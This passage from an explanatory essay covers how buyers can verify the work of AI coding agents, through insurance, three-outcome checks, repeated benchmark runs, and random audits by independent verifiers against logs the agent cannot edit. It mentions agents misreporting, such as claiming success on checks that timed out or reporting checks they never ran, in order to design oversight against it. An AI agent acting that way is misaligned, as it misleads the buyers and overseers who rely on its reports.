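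Insurance may also make a seller less careful, because the insurer bears part of the cost of the seller's false reports. The insurer can counter this by charging more to cover agents that misreport. Sellers of honest agents would benefit only if the insurer checked reports against logs. If it counted every admitted failure as poor performance, it would raise their premiums too.

A buyer can learn more about its own jobs by running its own tests. Zafar, who develops software for coding agents, argues that a check should have three possible outcomes: success, failure or inconclusive. In his experience, many companies' systems treat an inconclusive check as a success. For example, they let a change go ahead when a test ran out of time, because the test found no errors. His own program, Loom, doesn't confirm that a part of the code is unused merely because a search found nothing that uses it,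 since the search may have missed something. It reports that a change is fully covered only if every check ran to the end.

Buyers would help honest agents by recording "not established" as a separate result from success or failure. An agent that admits it could not finish a check would then score differently from one that failed, and an unsupported claim of success would not earn full marks.

Agents' results on such tests vary by chance. In the harness study that Dickson describes, rerunning the same set-up on the 45 hardest tasks changed the outcome on a median of 13% of them, about six tasks. Switching harnesses changed no more outcomes than that. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a test can shift scores by more than the gap between leading models. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore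 run both several times with the same computing resources.

Independent verifiers can do this for buyers that lack the time or skill. They should not depend on the developer for their next job. Before the trial in Gujarat, auditors there depended on the factories they audited for future work. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents to interview and test other agents, which would make verification cheaper. A verifying agent can also report checks it did not run, so somebody would have to compare a sample of its reports with its logs.

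The cost of verification depends mostly on how many jobs the verifier repeats. If a full check costs as much as the original review, checking every job doubles the bill, while checking one in twenty at random adds 5%. At that rate, a small buyer that orders ten reviews a year would have one checked every two years, so it would be better off sharing a verifier with other customers of the same agent. The developer must not know in advance which jobs the verifier will choose, and the contract has to give the verifier access to logs that the agent cannot edit.
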